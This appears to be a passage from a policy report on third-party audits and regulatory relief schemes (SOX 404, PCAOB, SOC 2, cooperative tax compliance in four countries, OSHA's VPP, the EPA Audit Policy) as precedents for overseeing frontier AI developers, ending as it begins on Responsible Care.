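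More recent estimates use total audit fees, because auditors rarely charge separately for their work on controls. For its 2025 report, GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. In the year they lost it, the median fee increase was $219,000, or 13% of the audit fee. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies had their controls tested early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO estimated that losing the exemption raised fees by 19%. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all listed companies.

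Auditors' fees are only about half the cost of complying with section 404. In a survey of companies from around 2007 and 2008, Alexander and colleagues found average annual costs of $676,000 for the auditor's work on controls, $434,000 for the company's own staff, $208,000 for consultants and $83,000 for everything else. Smaller companies spend less in total than larger ones but more in proportion to their assets. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Several biotechnology companies said they would rather spend such money on research.

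The benefits are harder to measure. A 2009 analysis by the data firm Audit Analytics, cited by GAO, looked at companies whose managers had declared their controls effective and counted how many later had to correct their accounts. The rate of corrections was 46% higher among companies where no auditor had checked the declaration. But those companies were also generally smaller, and small companies may make more errors for other reasons.

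In SEC data for 2014 to 2016, the audit's apparent effect depends on which companies are compared. On average, 2.5% of the small exempt companies made a major correction each year, against 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had the audit, though the mid-sized companies' rate might have been higher without it. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies and 4.0% for "emerging growth companies", mostly young firms that Congress exempted for up to five years after listing.

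Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) compared the fees saved by exempt companies with the losses from weaknesses that those companies had not disclosed. Whitehouse (2017) reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the result suggests investors are no better off with the exemption. The comparison relies on an estimate of how many weaknesses went unreported, because researchers can't observe that number directly. It still helps explain why managers and investors may disagree about the audit. Managers see the fee in this year's budget, while shareholders may bear the cost of an undiscovered weakness years later.

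The SEC's position on exempting companies from these audits has shifted. In 2011 its staff studied companies with between $75 million and $250 million of publicly held shares, and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011). In May 2026 the commission proposed to exempt every company with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares. The exemption would then cover about 81% of companies, which together hold about 6.5% of the market's publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*.

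The proposal would also exempt newly listed companies of any size, including any AI developer that sold shares to the public, for their first five years. A large new company now generally needs the audit from its second annual report. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal in its current form, arguing that it would turn an exemption Congress meant to be temporary, for growing companies, into the permanent default. The SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

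### What makes the opinion credible

The company chooses and pays its auditor, so investors need a reason to believe a favourable opinion. (An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described later, tested how much this arrangement distorts auditors' findings.) The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduces the conflict of interest in several ways. It bars auditors from keeping the books of the companies they audit and from selling them various other services. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, hires the auditor and sets the fee.

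Investors can also sue an auditor who approves false accounts, although in many cases they have to show that the auditor knew of the fraud or was reckless. Clients may leave too, as Arthur Andersen's did before it closed its audit business in 2002.

The act also created the PCAOB, which registers accounting firms, inspects them and punishes violations. Its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on fees from the accounting firms. Directors told the PCAOB that they use its inspection reports to compare their auditor with others, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. A poor report can therefore damage a firm's reputation with the people who hire it.

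Inspection may also change how thoroughly auditors work. A company director told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The director blamed the PCAOB's growing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the auditing standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. If the director is right, inspectors can make an audit much more demanding without any change to the written rules.

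The PCAOB's political position has weakened. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY, and three other new board members. The SEC's chairman promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors", according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The PCAOB brought fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024.

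Under Logothetis, the board has asked for comments on its strategic priorities, including possible changes to its inspections (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). He also told staff to prepare a further request for comments on a delayed quality-control standard for accounting firms. That request would probably ask whether some of the standard's requirements are unnecessary. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). The board continues to operate, and by 1 October it had updated its plans for new standards and rules after its first public consultation on them (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026).

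Even with these safeguards, auditors often miss serious problems. Radu and Zanella (2023), whose study GAO summarises, examined 53 companies that had to correct their accounts and 53 that did not. Auditors had warned of ineffective controls at about a third of the first group, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had given the other two-thirds favourable opinions, which they revised only after the problems became public. Auditors gave unfavourable opinions to only about 6% of the companies with reliable accounts, so their warnings were still informative.

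Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) looked at 127 fraud cases and found that auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 36 of them, or 28%. These auditors had legal access to the company's records, an established standard and a regulator checking their work. Expecting an auditor of AI developers to do better without any of these advantages would require strong evidence.

### SOC 2 reports and customers' demand

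Companies also buy reviews of their security controls when no regulator requires them. Before a business stores data with a cloud provider, its security staff may ask the provider for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An independent accounting firm examines the provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the provider can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

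A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months to a year. That makes it more informative about everyday practice than an opinion that applies only to the last day of the year.

A provider without a SOC 2 report may lose a sale, so a small company that has little to gain from auditing its financial controls may still pay for a report to win one large customer. Unlike the tax and safety programmes described in the next sections, this market doesn't depend on a state offering to treat the company more leniently.

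But customers have less power over the quality of the review than a regulator would. The provider chooses the auditor and the systems the report covers, and usually shares it only with customers and others who have agreed to keep it confidential. The PCAOB doesn't inspect the work, since its authority covers audits of listed companies and brokers. Customers who read the report closely can object to a narrow scope or a long list of exceptions, but those who need it only for a purchasing checklist have little reason to favour a provider with a more demanding auditor.

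Customers also ask mainly about risks to themselves. A bank that uses an AI model wants to know whether the developer protects the bank's data, and a SOC 2 report can help answer that. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the developer would delay a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the people such a weapon would harm are not the developer's customers.

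## Cooperative tax compliance in the Netherlands, the United States, Italy and Austria

Several tax authorities offer large companies an arrangement called cooperative compliance. A company that joins shows the authority its tax control framework, the internal controls it uses to make sure its tax returns are correct, and reports doubtful claims early. In return, the authority responds to those claims quickly, audits the company less and in some countries reduces penalties. In Italy and Austria, a private professional also has to vouch for the company's controls. The Italian and Austrian programmes are the closest precedents for a state rewarding companies that pass an outside review of their internal controls.

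| Country | Programme | Who judges the tax controls | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Horizontal monitoring, since 2005 | The tax authority | Quick answers and less auditing afterwards |
| United States | Compliance Assurance Process, since 2005 | The tax authority | Agreement on most issues before it files its return |
| Italy | *Adempimento collaborativo*, since 2015 | At first the tax authority, now an independent accountant or lawyer | Fast advance rulings, lower penalties and a shorter period for reassessment |
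| Austria | *Begleitende Kontrolle* (accompanying control), since 2019 | An auditor or tax adviser | Continuous contact with the tax office in place of the ordinary audit |

### What each side offers

The law is unclear about many items in a large company's tax return. Suppose a manufacturer builds a new production line and claims $10 million in tax credits because part of the work was research. The tax authority may disagree, but the company usually finds out only in an audit that starts after it has filed. American audits of large corporations took four years on average, and appeals could add more time, according to GAO's *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013). Until the dispute is settled, the company may have to hold a reserve in its accounts in case it loses the claim.

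The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has promoted a way to settle such questions sooner. Companies that disclose more about their tax positions can expect more certainty about how the authority will treat them, according to FM magazine's *OECD releases framework for co-operative tax compliance* (2013). An earlier OECD study had recommended relationships based on trust and cooperation. The OECD's 2013 report, *Co-operative Compliance*, added that a company's tax control framework can give the authority an objective basis for that trust. If the authority knows that the framework catches ordinary mistakes, it can spend its time on the few claims where the two sides read the law differently.

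The OECD's *Co-operative Tax Compliance* followed in 2016 with guidance on what a framework should contain. The company needs a tax strategy that covers all its transactions, people responsible for carrying it out, written procedures, regular tests and a way to show outsiders that the system works. *Guidance on corporate tax governance*, from New Zealand's tax authority, Inland Revenue, advises a company's leaders to set the framework themselves rather than let it grow out of many separate decisions.

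The OECD's 2016 guidance also distinguishes errors that matter to investors from errors that matter to a tax authority. An auditor of a multinational's accounts might ignore any error below $50 million, but if a subsidiary in a small country understates its profit by $5 million, the error could matter to that country's tax authority. A favourable audit of financial controls, of the kind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, therefore doesn't show that the tax controls are good enough.

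In *When Are Enhanced Relationship Tax Compliance Programs Mutually Beneficial?*, De Simone, Sansing and Seidman (2013) use a mathematical model to ask when the exchange helps both sides. The company wants to pay less tax and the authority wants to collect what the law allows, but both can gain because together they spend less on disputes. Companies in the programme are less inclined to make weak claims, and the authority is less inclined to challenge strong ones.

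Suppose a company has eight strong claims and two weak ones, and each dispute costs the two sides $1 million between them. An authority that can't tell the claims apart might dispute all ten, at a cost of $10 million. If the company's disclosures let the authority dispute only the two weak ones, the cost falls to $2 million. But by disclosing, the company gives up the chance that the authority will miss a weak claim, so a company that relies on weak claims has good reason to stay out of cooperative compliance.

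### The Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority began horizontal monitoring in 2005 with a small group of very large companies. Each signed a short agreement in which the company promised to raise any tax position the authority might disagree with, and the authority promised to give its view promptly. The agreement didn't change how much tax the company owed. The authority later extended the programme to smaller businesses through their tax advisers.

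A committee chaired by the tax professor Leo Stevens evaluated the programme in 2012. It supported the approach but found that the authority had too little data to show what the programme had achieved. The authority has since narrowed the programme and reserves its most intensive individual attention for about a hundred of the largest and most complex organisations.

Dutch companies don't need a certificate from an outside professional to take part, so the tax authority's own staff have to judge each tax control framework. This keeps the judgement with public officials, but the number of companies they can examine properly depends on how many skilled staff the authority has, a constraint that also limited the American programme.

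### The United States

When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched the Compliance Assurance Process in 2005, it already let companies settle single items before filing their tax returns. According to the law firm Miller Canfield, Donald Korb, then the IRS's chief counsel, said that settling every important item in a year this way would be the "ultimate pre-filing agreement".

The IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria* requires applicants to have assets of at least $10 million and accounts with a clean opinion from an independent auditor. It also excludes companies whose disputes with a government agency would limit the IRS's access to their current tax records. A new applicant may have no more than three past years open for examination, and the IRS must expect to close them within 12 months. New applicants also complete a questionnaire about their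 tax control framework, which the IRS judges itself, although it relies on a private auditor for the accounts.

The IRS's *Compliance assurance process (CAP)* sets out the timetable. If the manufacturer finishes its production line on 1 March, it has 30 days to tell the IRS about the credit it plans to claim, and 90 days from 1 March to supply all the details. The IRS then ordinarily has 90 days to agree or disagree. Within 30 days of filing the return, a company officer signs a statement that it matches what the two sides agreed. If nothing remains in dispute by the 45th day after filing, the IRS issues a full acceptance letter. Otherwise it issues a partial one, and an ordinary examination covers the remaining issues.

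The IRS reviews only completed transactions and gives no advice about planned ones. The manufacturer therefore learns early whether it can keep the credit, but only after it has built the line.

Companies with a good record move on to lighter review. In the lightest form, the company submits its accounts and supporting documents, followed by a draft return 30 days before filing, and the IRS checks that they are consistent. If a company answers late or hides an important issue, and doesn't resolve the IRS's concerns within 30 days of a written notice, the IRS can remove it from the programme and audit it in the ordinary way. Members keep their right to appeal, but the IRS lists "frequently filing claims or requesting appeals" among the signs that a company is unsuitable. A company that wants to stay in the programme may therefore be reluctant to contest a decision.

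The programme began with 17 companies, which the IRS chose partly because they had a good working relationship with it and didn't take aggressive tax positions. Membership reached 178 in 2012, according to *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. In the mid-2010s the IRS stopped taking new applicants while it reviewed the programme, then reopened it with revised rules for the 2020 tax year. More than 100 companies remained in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026).

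Eligibility has widened again since the review. New applicants for 2021 had to be publicly traded (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020), but privately held corporations can now apply too. The IRS opened applications for 2027 in September (IRS, 2026) and has announced no substantive changes to the entry rules.

Even at its peak, the programme attracted only a small share of eligible companies. *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits* (Beck and Lisowsky, 2014) used confidential IRS data and found that companies with moderate reserves for doubtful tax positions were more likely to join than those with small or large reserves. This fits the model by De Simone and colleagues. A company with few doubtful claims gains little from early answers, and one with many may fear the consequences of disclosure. If so, the programme is unlikely to attract the companies that most concern the tax authority.

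Companies that don't join may face an ordinary audit, which is a serious prospect for the largest. In the 2025 financial year, the IRS closed 281 audits of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets and recommended an average of $30.6 million in extra tax per audit. Morgan Lewis counts nearly 600 corporate groups of that size. A corporation with $10 million in assets also qualifies for the programme, but it has far less to fear from an audit and so less reason to apply.

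The IRS has protected this part of its work while shrinking overall. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026), its audit revenue fell by 35% in the 2025 financial year as thousands of enforcement workers left, but it opened 17% more large corporate audits than the year before. Members may be getting less relief than they expected. Morgan Lewis, which advises corporate taxpayers, understands that many IRS agents in the programme have been sending members significantly more document requests.

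### Italy

Italy created its regime with Legislative Decree 128 of 2015. At first most applicants needed a turnover of at least €10 billion, and the Revenue Agency validated each company's tax control framework itself. Legislative Decree 221 of 2023 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni in materia di adempimento collaborativo*, 2023) opened the regime to smaller companies and gave private professionals the job of certifying frameworks.

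The turnover threshold fell to €750 million in 2024 and €500 million in 2026, and will fall to €100 million in 2028. The government probably turned to private certifiers partly because each reduction brings in companies that the Revenue Agency would otherwise have to examine itself. The certifiers must be independent accountants or lawyers with specific qualifications. A company hires one to certify that its framework meets the required standard, and then applies to join.

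The certifiers had to wait for detailed rules. The decree took effect in January 2024, but the Ministry of Economy and Finance didn't issue its regulation on certifiers until November (MEF, 2024). *Italian Revenue Agency publishes guidelines for adoption of a tax control framework* (Vincenti and Valente, 2025) describes the agency's guidelines for building a framework, which appeared on 10 January 2025. For most of the first year, a company knew that it needed a certificate but not exactly what a certifier would look for. The signatories of the White House accord could face the same problem for about a month.

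Members get several benefits, and the law defines them more precisely than in the other three countries:

- **Advance rulings.** A member can ask how the law applies to a specific case in which it sees a tax risk, and the Revenue Agency should normally answer within 45 days. Legislative Decree 128 provides for this shortened procedure, according to the preamble of another ministry regulation, MEF (2024). The manufacturer could use it before building the production line, which the American programme doesn't allow.
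- **Administrative penalties.** The company pays no penalty on a risk that it disclosed promptly and fully before filing, as long as it then did what it had described. For lesser risks that it had included in its own map of tax risks, the penalty falls by half and can't exceed the legal minimum. Neither relief covers fraud.
- **Criminal penalties.** A dossier from the Parlamento italiano, Italy's parliament, describes the instructions that legislators gave the government for the reform. They include removing criminal penalties, particularly for inaccurate returns, for members that had cooperated and fully disclosed the risk beforehand.
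- **Time limits.** The Revenue Agency can normally reassess a return until the end of the fifth year after the company files it. The reform takes two years off this period for members with a certified framework. It takes off another year if a professional also certifies that the company applied the tax rules correctly.

The first certificate covers the company's system for preventing errors, and the second covers whether the company got its taxes right in a given year. A company with a good system could still misread a difficult rule, so it gets the extra year off for having the result checked as well as the controls.

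A certifier whose client wants a lower penalty has a reason to be lenient. Italy guards against this mainly by making false certification risky for the professional. A further decree added sanctions for it in August 2024, according to the Senato della Repubblica, the upper house of parliament, and BDO's *TaxNews speciale Cooperative Compliance*. An accountant or lawyer who gave one client a false certificate would also risk a career that depends on many other clients.

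There are still few certifiers. Rizzardi, in *Tax control framework alla prova dello studio*, written after the threshold fell to €500 million, counts 135 accountants qualified as certifiers and calls them a small vanguard. That may be enough while membership is limited to very large companies, but it could become a bottleneck in 2028, because certifying a framework takes knowledge of the company's tax affairs, its accounting systems and how its staff work.

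Because the checks moved from public to private, some members joined when the Revenue Agency itself approved the framework, while newer ones rely on a certifier. Corporate groups can contain both kinds of members. Diritto Bancario (2026) reports that the agency has had to clarify how subsidiaries can join when the agency had already approved the parent company's framework under the old rules.

Companies below the threshold can adopt a certified framework and receive relief from penalties without joining the full regime, according to Vincenti and Valente in *Italy introduces optional tax control framework regime*. Both work for a tax advisory firm that sponsored the article, so they have an interest in promoting the option. Pizzano (2025) reports in *Verso l'estensione del Tax Control Framework alle Pmi* that the deputy finance minister and the head of the Revenue Agency spoke in June 2025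 of extending the regime to small and medium-sized businesses.

### Austria

Austria tested cooperative compliance before putting it into law. *Entwicklung und Bedeutung von Steuerkontrollsystemen in Österreich* (Macho and Schrottmeyer, 2021) reports that the pilot included 17 corporate groups with 200 tax numbers between them. The pilot therefore tested 17 relationships, although the number of taxpayers makes it look larger.

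During the pilot, the tax office's own auditors checked whether each group had a tax control system and later whether it worked. SWK-Spezial's *Begleitende Kontrolle* (2018) explains that the permanent law instead requires each applicant company to submit an auditor's or tax adviser's opinion on its system. As in Italy, the state handed the detailed examination to private professionals when it expanded the programme beyond a small group of participants.

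In Austria, companies with annual revenue above €40 million, a much lower threshold than Italy's, can apply for accompanying control, which replaces the ordinary audit. Admitted companies must disclose more than other taxpayers and stay in regular contact with the tax office for large businesses (JUSLINE, *§ 153a BAO Merkmale der begleitenden Kontrolle*). In *Jahressteuergesetz 2018 Begleitende Kontrolle statt Außenprüfung?*, Mitterlehner (2018) says companies benefit by being checked as they go along, under fixed rules, instead of years later.

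Even when a company has the outside opinion, the tax office confirms that it meets the legal conditions before admitting it. If the company hasn't had an ordinary audit in the past five years, the office also carries one out first, according to JUSLINE's text of section 153c. The audit gives the office its own evidence about the company's taxes, which it can compare with the expert's view of the controls.

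The expert first assesses how the company has set up its system. The company must document its controls well enough for someone else to check them, and keep the documents up to date. The regulation, as reproduced on gesetzefinden.at, requires the assessment to cover every company in a group that applies together, so the group can't present only its best-run subsidiary.

A company that has just built its system has no record of using it, so the first opinion can provide little evidence about whether the system works in practice. The company can join with evidence about design alone. To stay in, it must renew the opinion at least every three years, according to JUSLINE, and after major changes to the system. Each later opinion must assess whether the system is effective. This resembles moving from a Type 1 SOC 2 report to a Type 2.

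The tax office must regularly check that the opinion exists and is plausible. According to JUSLINE's text of section 153e, it can also examine the taxes covered by the programme at any time. A lenient opinion might therefore get a company into the programme without protecting it from a later examination. Three years is still a long time between opinions if the system deteriorates gradually and never changes enough to require a new one.

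Austria keeps more control over members than Italy does but promises them less. An Italian member knows how many years it has gained and which penalties it will avoid. The Austrian reward is mainly a different way of dealing with the tax office, which is harder to value in advance and depends more on how officials behave. In both countries, the tax authority can still correct a certifier's mistake, because a favourable opinion doesn't settle how much tax the company owes.

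### Whether members pay more of what they owe

There is good evidence that companies in the American programme got answers sooner. TIGTA compared audits that the IRS closed between 2007 and 2011 for corporations with more than $250 million in assets.

| Five-year average | Compliance Assurance Process | Ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|
| Months from filing to the end of the audit | 8.5 | 39.4 |
| IRS staff hours per return | 2,911 | 855 |
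| Extra tax recommended per return | $8.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Extra tax recommended per staff hour | $2,939 | $8,448 |

Companies also seem to value this. In surveys during the pilot, most members wanted to continue, although surveys of members are less likely to reach companies that dislike a voluntary programme. Their repeated applications are stronger evidence, since members must reapply every year. However, some companies and IRS officials told GAO that the other side lacked cooperation or urgency, according to Compliance Week.

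The figures don't show whether members' tax returns became more accurate. The extra tax per return was higher in the programme, but it came mostly from disputes the two sides couldn't settle before filing. If the manufacturer dropped a bad $10 million claim after talking to the IRS, that money wouldn't appear in the table. TIGTA found that the IRS had no reliable way to measure the results of the work before filing, which took 77% of the staff hours.

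GAO similarly found in 2013 that the IRS had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals. The question was still open twelve years later, when TIGTA (2025) planned a new audit to determine whether the programme helps the IRS enforce complex tax filings and identify expensive violations.

Selection makes it harder to tell whether these programmes improve compliance, as it does for workplace safety programmes. The IRS chose its first members partly for their good behaviour, and Italy and Austria admit only companies that already have a control system an expert will approve. Members could therefore file more accurate tax returns than other companies even if the programme had no effect. An authority could learn more by auditing random samples of members and of similar companies that wanted to join but had to wait.

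Defenders of the programmes can argue that attracting compliant companies is useful in itself, because an authority that can quickly confirm a company is reliable can send its auditors elsewhere. That argument depends on the programme saving staff time, and the American one used more than three times as many hours per return as an ordinary audit. TIGTA warned that this could leave fewer auditors for large companies that break the law and don't volunteer. The hours fell from 4,348 per return in 2007 to 2,450 in 2011, and the IRS has since added the lighter forms of review for companies with a good record. Italy and Austria save officials' time by making the company pay a private expert to do much of the initial work.

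Critics also object that large companies get better treatment than smaller ones. A small business with a difficult tax question can't expect a team of officials to answer it within 90 days. Supporters reply that members follow the same law and owe the same tax as they would outside the programme, and that the authority only adjusts its checks to the risk. That reply is more convincing for the Dutch and American programmes than for Italy's, where a member can pay a lower penalty than another company that made the same mistake. Supporters of Italy's programme can answer that the member disclosed the risk in advance, and that smaller companies can earn similar relief through the optional scheme. But smaller companies would first have to pay for a control system and a certificate, which is a greater burden for them than for large companies.

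## Relief from inspections and penalties in workplace safety and environmental law

Safety and environmental law is a closer comparison for frontier AI developers than tax, for two reasons. First, a tax authority can correct a certifier's mistake later, but a fatal explosion can't be undone, and the people it kills are usually workers or neighbours who had no say in how the company ran its controls. Second, serious accidents are rare, so a company can neglect a dangerous fault for years before anything happens. Both points also apply to frontier AI.

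American workplace safety and environmental regulators offer fewer inspections and lower penalties, two of the benefits described earlier. The chemical industry's experience with a code of conduct shows what can happen without an outside check.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal safety rules in American workplaces, but there are far too many workplaces for it to inspect regularly. In 1982 it created the Voluntary Protection Programs to recognise sites whose safety systems go beyond its standards. OSHA takes member sites off its routine inspection list but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

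GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes the entry conditions at the time. A site needed committed managers, involved workers, a thorough hazard analysis, procedures for controlling hazards, and safety training, all in place for at least a year. It also needed injury and illness rates below its industry's average, no open enforcement action, and no wilful violation in the previous three years.

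Three to five reviewers then spent about four days at the site. They checked the injury records, interviewed managers and workers, and walked through the plant. The site had to correct any hazard they found before OSHA would admit it to the program. Members at the top level, called Star, had another on-site review every three to five years. In each year between reviews, they reported their injury rates and an assessment of their own safety system.

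Some reviewers are volunteers from other member sites. OSHA calls them the backbone of the programme because they let it reach more workplaces with limited staff. They also know how a factory works in practice, but they may be reluctant to fail a company whose employees could one day review their own employer.

Injury rates are a useful check on what managers say about their controls, but they can mislead at small sites. Suppose an industry averages 2.4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a site with 50 workers has an underlying rate 50% higher. By chance, its recorded rate would be below the industry average in about 46% of single years and 21% of three-year periods. By 2008, 39% of member sites had 100 workers or fewer. Injury rates also mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they give little information about whether a chemical plant has controlled the risk of an explosion.

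### Deaths at member sites

The number of member sites grew from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because OSHA gave its regional offices annual targets for new members. GAO found that OSHA was much better at admitting sites to the programme than at removing them.

Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA's policy required its regional staff to review each site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. GAO found no record of these reviews in the programme's files, so it interviewed the staff and read the separate inspection files. Five sites had withdrawn, and OSHA had put five others on probation for a year. OSHA had let 17 stay until their next scheduled review, and had not yet reviewed the other three because its inspectors were still investigating. One of the 17 had three fatal accidents in five years.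 Another site kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious.

These deaths show that OSHA often kept its promise of fewer inspections without checking whether the site still deserved them. Member sites employed hundreds of thousands of people, so the deaths don't establish that these sites were more dangerous than others.

GAO also found that 12% of sites had a three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0, compared with an industry average of 2.4. The reported rates were also unreliable. Among sampled sites with usable data, 35% reported rates that differed from those OSHA found on its visits. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional staff had not obtained the approval they needed to check workers' medical records.

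Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's limits on injury rates to pressure them not to report injuries. Similarly, if a state rewarded AI developers for having few recorded incidents, their staff would have a reason to record fewer.

OSHA defended the programme by pointing out that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages. But a site needed a low rate to join, and OSHA had not compared members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had also paid the polling company Gallup to study the programme's effects, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether the programme worked.

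In August 2009, the acting head of OSHA ordered regional offices to tighten their administration of the programme (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). But in 2013 the Labor Department's inspector general concluded that OSHA's controls still weren't enough to ensure that only exemplary sites stayed in the programme.

OSHA revised the rules of its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in June 2026. Members' safety systems must now have seven elements, including regular evaluation of the system and coordination with contractors and staffing agencies. J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) also describes a new Elite level for sites that have held Star status for at least 15 consecutive years. The members' association supports the changes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs*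 (2026).

Some lawmakers in Congress want to put the programme into law. A U.S. House of Representatives committee text (2025) would guarantee that members of the programme are exempt from routine inspections and forbid OSHA to charge for membership. It would also require performance goals and measures for the programme, which GAO had recommended 16 years earlier. At a hearing on the idea, some witnesses and lawmakers worried that it would weaken OSHA's enforcement powers, according to National Law Review. They also discussed how to remove members whose standards slip.

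### Lower penalties for reporting violations

Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Audit Policy, a company that finds and reports its own violation can avoid much of the penalty. The company doesn't need an outside auditor or the agency's prior approval of its controls.

A civil penalty for breaking environmental law usually has two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by not complying, and the other, the gravity-based part, reflects how serious the violation was. EPA waives the whole gravity-based part if the company meets nine conditions:

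1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking compliance.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, outside any monitoring that the law required.
3. It told the EPA within 21 days.
4. It acted before the government or a plaintiff would probably have found the violation.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
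7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site within three years, or as part of a wider pattern across its sites within five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't break a specific order or agreement.
9. It cooperated with the agency.

If a company meets every condition except the first, the gravity-based part of the penalty falls by 75%. The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that disclose in this way (EPA, 2000).

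Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off the purchase of a filter, and the gravity-based part of the penalty would be $600,000. If the repair costs the same whether or not the company reports the violation, a company that cares only about the fine can compare its options:

| What happens | Savings recovered | Gravity-based part | Total | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught exceeds |
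|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports and meets all nine conditions | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | 25% |
| The company reports but didn't find the violation systematically | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 | 44% |
| The company stays silent and an inspector finds the violation | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | – |

Even the full reduction is worth little to this company if inspectors rarely visit. The risk of prosecution or bad publicity would make reporting more attractive, and legal fees would make it less so. (A later section applies a more general version of this comparison to AI developers.)

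The second condition is a problem for lawmakers who want both compulsory audits and voluntary disclosure. A company can't normally get the reduction for a violation it found through monitoring that the law required. If a law obliged AI developers to have annual audits and copied this condition, the developers would get no relief for reporting what those audits found. Removing the condition would encourage disclosure, but it would also reward companies for checks they had to make anyway.

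Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures under the policy between 1995 and 2020, and the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. One refusal involved a release that forced an evacuation, and another involved an employee's death. The small number of refusals could mean that companies catch most problems before they become dangerous, or that they mostly report minor ones.

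The policy remains in use. Kelley Drye's *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) says that for the vast majority of disclosures the agency seeks only the money the company saved by breaking the rules, and may waive even that if the amount is insignificant. Kelley Drye is a law firm that advises companies on such disclosures.

### When companies keep their promises

Jodi Short, a law professor, and Michael Toffel, a business professor, have studied which companies use the Audit Policy and whether they behave better afterwards. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure. This fits the calculation above, because a recent inspection makes the next one seem more likely. Facilities were also more likely to report violations if they had immunity from prosecution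 for what they disclosed.

Disclosure also seems to predict better behaviour. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections and other enforcement away from these companies, so the better compliance records are hard to interpret on their own, since inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations.

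An earlier version of the paper, from 2008, gives more direct evidence. Toffel and Short looked at abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which depend less on how often inspectors visit. On average, these events declined at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but the evidence of a decline was strong only for facilities with clean records. A regulator that inspected every discloser less often would therefore relax its checks on some of the companies that most needed them.

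In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn why some companies follow through on such commitments and others don't. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were again less likely to follow through.

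This may be consistent with the finding that enforcement encourages disclosure. One explanation is that a threat can make a company sign up, but a company that signs only to end the threat has little reason to do more once the threat has passed, unless inspections continue. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes the result as showing that regulators' monitoring matters more than their warnings. It also quotes Salzman, a law professor at Duke University, who says there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance.

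None of these studies assigned companies to the policy at random. As with the tax programmes, the companies that volunteered may have been improving anyway, so the studies are only weak evidence that lower penalties will reform a careless company.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, which 30% of Americans viewed favourably in 1980 and only 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

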